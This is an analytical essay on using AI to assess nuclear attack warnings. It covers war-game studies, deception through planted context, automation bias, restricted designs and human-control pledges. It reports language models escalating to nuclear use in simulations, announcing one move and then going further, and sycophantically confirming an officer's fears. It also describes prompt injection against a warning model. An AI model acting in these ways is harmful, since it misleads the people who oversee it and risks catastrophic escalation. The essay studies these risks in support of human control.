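### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated wars, mostly by having them choose a country's actions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate even in simplified conflicts. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that all five models in that study were willing to recommend nuclear weapons. GPT-4 explained one such choice by writing, "We have it! Let's use it."

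The most detailed recent study is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

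On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne showed the models only verbal descriptions of the options, but he scored each one for his analysis, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war.

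The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts and signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) highlighted the share of games with nuclear signalling and threats. Payne gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use. Both figures can be right, because the first counts games in which both sides signalled, while the second counts games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

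GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and the model did not choose all-out war in either. Payne's program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent accidents, and it did so in both games. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and lost to both rivals, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won 75% of those games. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other features of those scenarios. The deadlines also set when the game ended, not how long the model had to think. Even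 so, anyone testing a model for attack assessment should include the deadline it would face in use.

These rates do not show how well a model would judge an attack report. The game told the players what the other side had done, so they never had to judge whether an attack was real. They only had to choose a response, which depends on how a player weighs the possible losses as well as on what it believes. A model that was reckless in the game could still be good at telling a missile from a cloud. The instructions also encouraged boldness. Some players read that "this opportunity may not come again", and one leader's profile described a taste for risk. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

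Payne's data on forecasts are more relevant. In the games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of the opponent's next action missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers this generally accurate. The models did much worse when a cautious opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilization, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of threatening more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 instead launched a nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

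In another game, Gemini correctly warned that the same habit "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike" but still predicted no more than a nuclear threat. In an early-warning centre, the same error would mean missing an attack while giving a well-written explanation of why it was unlikely.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Only the player whose action had changed knew that it was an accident, and Payne reports that opponents could not distinguish such moves from deliberate ones. The game gave opponents little information for telling them apart, so this failure reflects the limits of context more than the limits of the models. Officers who correctly identify a missile would have the same difficulty telling whether anyone had meant to fire it.

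### No scored test with an alarm

No public test seems to have given a language model the sensor data and political background of an alarm like Petrov's and scored its assessment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates the tendencies of frontier models in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. It is useful to know whether a model tends towards restraint, but that does not establish whether it can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

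A small experiment with 113 people and two language models came closer. An AI decision aid indicated that a nuclear attack was likely, while early-warning data that a person could interpret suggested otherwise. After repeated good experiences with the aid, both the people and the models showed significant automation bias. That is a bad sign for plans to have a language model check the software that reads the sensors, because the model might defer to the software as an officer might. But the experiment tested trust in another system's output, not the ability to weigh a satellite signal against the political situation.

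A better test would use invented alarms, since any well-known one is probably in the training data. Researchers could keep the sensor readings fixed, change one item of context, such as a friendly speech or a missing ambassador, and measure how much the model's estimate changed. If a speech changed it as much as a reading from a second radar would, the model would be unsuitable. This test could show that a model is inconsistent or easily misled, but it couldn't establish accuracy, because the researchers would also have to invent what the world looks like on the day of a real attack.

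### Context that an enemy has planted

Planting a false news story is far easier than faking a missile plume in front of an infrared satellite. A government planning a surprise attack would want the other side's model to classify the political situation as calm. It could announce a missile exercise for the same day, send friendly messages and have officials talk about their holidays on calls it expected to be intercepted. A third party that wanted a war could plant signs of mobilization instead. Someone could also hide instructions to the model in a document it was likely to process, a method known as prompt injection.

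Payne's games show how effectively a false reputation can deceive a language model. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 points on the escalation scale, where the nuclear threshold lies, it went further than it had announced in 70% of its actions. Its opponents had these moves in their memory but failed to adapt.

Some political evidence is much harder to fake than other evidence. Khrushchev's presence in New York in 1960 was good evidence against an attack because a leader who planned to attack the United States would hardly choose to be there. A conciliatory press release is easy to issue even while preparing an attack, so it should barely change the estimate. A language model could learn this distinction, which some human analysts forget. But the designers would have to test for it specifically, because a model that processes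 mostly text will encounter far more press releases than actions that are hard to fake.

Another danger is counting repeated reports as independent evidence. Suppose that a report of suspicious activity is three times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, raising a probability of one in a million to almost 6%. If all ten repeat the same rumour, they should multiply the odds only by 3. This is the same common-cause error that affects sensors, but it is easier to create and harder to trace here because news outlets and intelligence agencies rewrite each other's material.

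The report on the Chinese ship could have spread in this way without any enemy involvement. A model monitoring for signs of war with China would have classified it as a hostile act. If Chinese forces had then reacted to the American aircraft, the model would have detected their reaction as a second warning sign, although both signs came from one chatbot's mistake. Recording where each claim originated would help, but here the record would have had to show that the claim came from a chatbot.

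### When a crisis makes a false alarm look true

A model that reads the news will rightly report a higher risk of attack in a crisis, but that higher prior makes every alarm more credible, including false ones, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Context helps most with false alarms in calm times, when officers already reject almost all of them.

A system that raises its prior in a crisis is also likely to overestimate the chance of attack, because a crisis increases false alarms as well as the danger itself. Both sides move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's equipment. If a crisis raised the illustrative machine's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% of harmless events, its likelihood ratio would fall from 990 to 99. With a prior of one in a thousand, an alarm would then have a 9% chance of being true. A system that adjusted the prior but kept the ratio at 990 would report 50%.

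The people asking the questions may add to the error. Defense One describes Princeton research which found that sycophantic AI, which tends to agree with the user, gives people false confidence and entrenches the views they already hold. An officer who fears an attack and asks a chatbot for signs of one will probably get a list. Something similar went wrong with VRYAN, but the chatbot's answer would arrive in seconds and be far more persuasive than a monthly score of 45.

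An alarm can also create the context that seems to confirm it. In June 1980, SAC's bomber crews started their engines in response to a warning of Soviet missiles. If the Soviet Union had noticed and raised its own alert, a model reading the intelligence would have found Soviet forces preparing for war a few minutes after the warning. The warning and the Soviet alert would have looked like independent evidence, although the warning had caused the alert.

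One precaution would be to freeze the estimate at the first alarm, which would give the commander a prior that the alarm had not influenced. But the frozen estimate would leave out crucial later messages, such as a call from Moscow to say that a missile had gone off by accident. If the system showed both the frozen and the current estimate, the commander could see from the gap between them how much of the apparent danger had arisen since the alarm. In a long crisis with several alarms, even the frozen estimate would include reactions to earlier ones.

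## Which uses of AI would leave people in control?

A warning centre could limit what an AI program is able to report, instead of trying to make every assessment it produces reliable. One proposal would confine AI to finding reasons an alarm might be false. Another would have it look for faulty sensors and leave people to judge whether there is an attack. Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but it is often unclear whether the promise covers assessing an alarm or only deciding to launch.

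### Looking only for false alarms

Sankaran proposed an algorithm that would generate arguments that no missiles had been fired when everyone feared an attack was on its way. He distinguished two kinds of stress on people in the chain of command. One comes from having too much information and too little time, and the military has used computers to reduce it since the 1950s. The other is the fear of killing millions of people by mistake, which faster processing does not relieve. In his view, accidental war has been avoided because individuals offered other explanations for alerts, so he wanted software that could generate such explanations too. Engineers would train it on past false alarms and failures of warning systems.

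He left the details open. In a strict version, an alarm from the existing system would start the program, which would compare the signal with known causes of false alarms, such as sunlit clouds, test data and garbled messages, and search launch notices and exercise schedules. If it found a match, it would show the officers the explanation and the evidence, which they could often check in seconds. Otherwise, it would show nothing. It could not report an attack or raise the alert level.

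Software that can confirm an attack can help to start a nuclear war by mistake. The restricted program, which cannot confirm an attack, can err in two other ways. It can fail to explain a false alarm, which leaves the officers roughly where they would have been without it, or it can explain away a real attack. A country could lose its silo-based missiles through the second error, but its submarines at sea would probably survive, and the first explosions would reveal the mistake. This tradeoff should appeal to someone who fears accidental war most, but not to a commander who doubts that enough forces or communications would survive.

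The restriction makes testing harder, however, because the program's most dangerous error, dismissing a real attack as a false alarm, is also the hardest to test for. A program trained only on false alarms would also learn that every alarm is false, so engineers would have to add real launches and simulated attacks to the training data for contrast.

### When the program finds nothing

If the program finds no innocent explanation for an alarm, an officer might take that as a sign that the attack is real, and would be partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm in a crisis has a 50% chance of being true, as in the earlier example, and that the program wrongly explains 2% of real attacks as false alarms. The table shows how the chance of a real attack, when the program finds no explanation, depends on the share of false alarms it can explain.

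| False alarms the program explains | Chance of a real attack if it offers an explanation | Chance of a real attack if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 83% |
| 99% | 2% | 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 52% |

If finding an explanation lowers the probability of an attack, finding none must raise it. Before the program runs, the two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the original 50%. A very good program that found no explanation would therefore come close to confirming an attack. Sankaran may have wanted some of this effect, since he hoped the software would reassure decision-makers "that they are sanctioning a valid and justified course of action".

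The last row shows why such reassurance can be dangerous. A program that explains 80% of familiar false alarms might explain only 10% of those with a new cause. Its failure to explain an alarm would then be almost no evidence of an attack. But officers who knew its usual record, and had no way of telling that they were facing an unfamiliar kind of alarm, would put the chance of an attack at 83% instead of 52%.

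The program could reduce this danger by listing which explanations it had ruled out and which it could not check. A message such as "No announced launch, no sunlight at this angle, network not checked" is more useful than a blank screen. The commander could also refuse to count the program's failure to find an explanation towards a high-confidence report, and still require confirmation from a second kind of sensor. But a president who knew about the program might ask what it had found, and would find it hard to ignore the answer "nothing".

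### An attack disguised as a false alarm

An enemy who understood the program could try to trigger it by firing during an announced test, attacking when the sun's position was likely to confuse the satellites, or making a sensor seem broken. Some of the best training examples are public because historians have described the famous false alarms in detail. Keeping the program secret would make this deception harder, but the enemy might still learn about it from how the country reacted to odd events.

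How much the enemy would gain from a false explanation depends on what the country plans to do after a warning. A country that relies on launching its silo-based missiles before the warheads arrive could lose them if its officers believed the explanation for ten minutes, but deceiving a country that plans to wait for explosions anyway would gain the enemy very little. A large attack would also be hard to disguise for long, since a research rocket could not explain hundreds of radar tracks. The officers should therefore treat an explanation as provisional and drop it when new evidence contradicts it. A small strike on the leadership or on command posts would be easier to hide, and it might be the kind that most needs prompt attention.

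### Checking the sensors

Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction or unreliable data. The program might report that a satellite's detector had overheated or that a radar was sending impossible values, but it would not assess whether missiles were coming.

Using AI to find sensor faults is a more modest task than using it to explain an alarm, and it is much easier to test because no one has to imagine a nuclear attack. Sensors run constantly, so engineers have years of data on how they behave when they work. Equipment also breaks often enough to provide real examples of faults, and technicians can deliberately introduce others on a test system and count how many the program finds.

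Fault detection would also have limited benefits. Of the five well-known false alarms, only those of 1979 and 1980 came from bad data inside the computers. In the other three, the sensors were working and had detected something real. A perfect fault detector would have reported that those sensors were working, and the officers might have trusted the alarms more. Even a known fault can cause a false alarm, as NORAD found on 6 June 1980.

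A correct report of a fault can also mislead. A radar can fail because its parts are worn or because somebody has attacked it. A report that a radar is unreliable should therefore include the probable cause, or a clear statement that the cause is unknown.

People's control also depends on what the program does with suspect data. If it flags a reading but leaves it on the screen, an officer can still decide that the reading matters, whereas a program that removes the reading has taken over part of the assessment. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional warning sergeant in 2028 who used to check each alarm against the sensor's settings and raw output. New machine learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible to him. He is still formally in charge of the report, but his approval is worth little because he can no longer make that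 check.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for certain nuclear tasks. Congress later put a statement on AI and nuclear weapons into the defence authorization act for 2025. The UN General Assembly made its own demands in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which also quotes two earlier pledges, one by the United States and China and the other by France and Britain. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in September 2026. The most recent text comes from the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, who met in December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human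 control of all weapons*.

| Text | Operative words | Does it cover attack assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Yes, if assessing an attack counts as "informing" |
| France and Britain | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, on the same condition |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
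| US defence authorization act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Yes, if those systems include the warning sensors |
| Chinese account of the September 2026 summit | "AI must be kept under human control" | Too general to tell |
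| Parties to the ban treaty, December 2026 | A warning about AI in "early warning systems" and a call for human control | It names early warning, but no nuclear-armed state took part |

"Informing" is the most important word in the table, because telling a president that missiles are on their way informs the decision. The American wording of 2022, from the Nuclear Posture Review, and the French and British pledge therefore appear to cover the assessment. The later American texts do not cover it. The 2024 statement with China would allow a machine to do the whole assessment as long as a person made the final choice. The Nuclear Posture Review also expressed one administration's policy, which a later one can replace without a vote.

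Even the broader wording leaves room for argument. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and enabled "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". If software interprets the data and an officer approves the result, a government can claim that a human was in the loop. None of the texts specifies how much time the officer must have or what the officer must be able to see.

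The first paragraph of Resolution 80/23 demands human control over the systems as a whole. The second is narrower and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A program that only assessed attacks would comply with that declaration, however much it influenced the president.

The countries with nuclear weapons did not support the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China must have abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained. France and Britain rejected a demand that closely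 resembles their own promise. They may have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, or to other parts of the text, more than to human control itself.

The American delegation explained its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general by citing its fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This objection applies to any international rules on AI, so better drafting would probably not have won the American vote.

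Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration, reproduced in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

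Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the 2024 statement by the United States and China a valuable first step, with much work still to do. The September 2026 summit added a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks points out that these have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and are best seen as ways to build confidence. But if one country's warning program failed and its bombers took off, its government could still use the channel to explain why before the other country's analysts drew their own conclusions.

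### From a promise to a procedure

The Arms Control Today article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) had recommended that unofficial talks between experts cover practical ways to assure human oversight. It also called for nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models. Such a moratorium would need to define "high-risk" by what a program does, because a simple filter that hides tracks from officers could be more dangerous than a far more capable model that only translates launch notices.

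The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, proposes fail-safe reviews as a way to find such programs. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well a country's nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the article, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that take account of AI.

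Williams considers a "human in the loop" insufficient because AI is also entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. All of these can affect how a leader interprets a warning, even if the official warning system contains no AI. She also doubts that human control means much when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has left them so little time to decide that they have to rely on it. The necessary knowledge is split, since most people who build frontier models do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

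A review could trace each piece of information that reaches the commander and identify every program that selects, scores or rewrites it. It could then establish whether an officer can reach the original data, and whether two apparently separate checks rely on the same model. This would expose dangers that no pledge about "the decision" covers. But Williams notes that earlier reviews may have assumed that engineers could adequately test and validate the technology, which may not hold for AI. An independent panel would face the same lack of data from real nuclear attacks as the program's manufacturer. Governments would also keep most findings secret, so a rival would learn little about whether the other side's system was safe.

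A government could also replace the vague requirement of human control with a maximum rate of false attack verdicts, much as aviation authorities set one for catastrophic failures. Proving that a system met the limit would be difficult, since even a limit of one false verdict in 1,000 years requires about 3,000 years of representative evidence.

A numerical standard is much more practical for the human check. Suppose the government required crews to catch at least 95% of the errors that instructors plant in a program's output, within the time a real alarm would allow. By the rule of three, catching about 60 planted errors in a row would show with 95% confidence that crews met this standard. Instructors could run that many in a simulator within weeks. The result would apply only to the kinds of error instructors had thought of, and crews would be more suspicious in a test than on an ordinary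 night. Still, unlike a promise of human control, the test would reveal a crew that merely approves whatever it sees. A government could also set a minimum time for the check and drop the program wherever a missile's flight time did not allow that long.

### Giving people more time

All these safeguards have to work within the few minutes a president would have to decide whether to launch on warning. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) thinks AI could make nuclear command safer, but recommends changing launch policy to give leaders more time to consider the AI's output. Leaders could move away from launch on warning, or "de-alert" the missiles in silos so that they can't be launched at short notice.

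In the model by Barrett and colleagues, giving leaders twice as much time has the same effect as software that lets officers explain an alarm twice as fast. If leaders could wait an hour, the formula gives a chance of less than one in ten million that the alarm would still be unexplained at the deadline. That figure is far too low to believe, because some faults would take much longer than average to trace, but more time would clearly make an unexplained alarm less likely. Giving leaders that hour would not require proof that a program was reliable.

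With more time, there would also be much less reason to use a program that judges a report in seconds. Programs that look for faults and harmless explanations would become more useful, because people could check their findings.

Falcone and colleagues support a policy that keeps more of the deterrent threat. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander, calls it "decide under attack". After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the alarm proved false. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the forces would still carry out the order. The sergeant in their story could report an alarm and keep checking it, knowing that a correction would still come in time.

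Delaying a launch order adds a risk, because the strike would go ahead if the president lost contact with the forces before cancelling it. Under launch on warning, a president who cannot reach the forces cannot start a war by mistake. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake a convincing attack across several systems and then disrupt communications. They reply that after a false alarm no warheads would have destroyed the links, so other ways of sending the cancellation should remain. That is less reassuring if one intruder has access to both the warning computers and the links, or if a single fault affects both.

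Defenders of launch on warning argue that merely having the option helps prevent an attack. An enemy who plans to destroy the missiles in their silos has to consider that the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. If he knows that the president will wait, he can count on hitting the missiles on the ground. He may also hope to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order the surviving weapons launched. On this view, a country that gave up the option would reduce the risk of accidental war but make a deliberate attack more tempting. Chambers and colleagues add that a president who has the option can always decline to use it.

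Falcone and colleagues doubt that a president is as free as that suggests, because the option creates pressure to act quickly and makes hesitating politically damaging. They also question whether the silos are as vulnerable as the argument requires. Simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology indicated that hundreds of American missiles would survive a Russian first strike. Another analysis they cite found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after the strike than before it, because many Russian silos would already be empty.

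Those calculations concern Russia alone, and they could change. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal is growing. A threat to the submarines would matter even more, because they are the main reason a president can wait. The former officials on ChinaTalk discussed whether future AI could let an enemy track submarines at sea. If it did, the deterrence argument for launching on warning would become much stronger, and leaders would face more pressure to accept a fast assessment from a machine.
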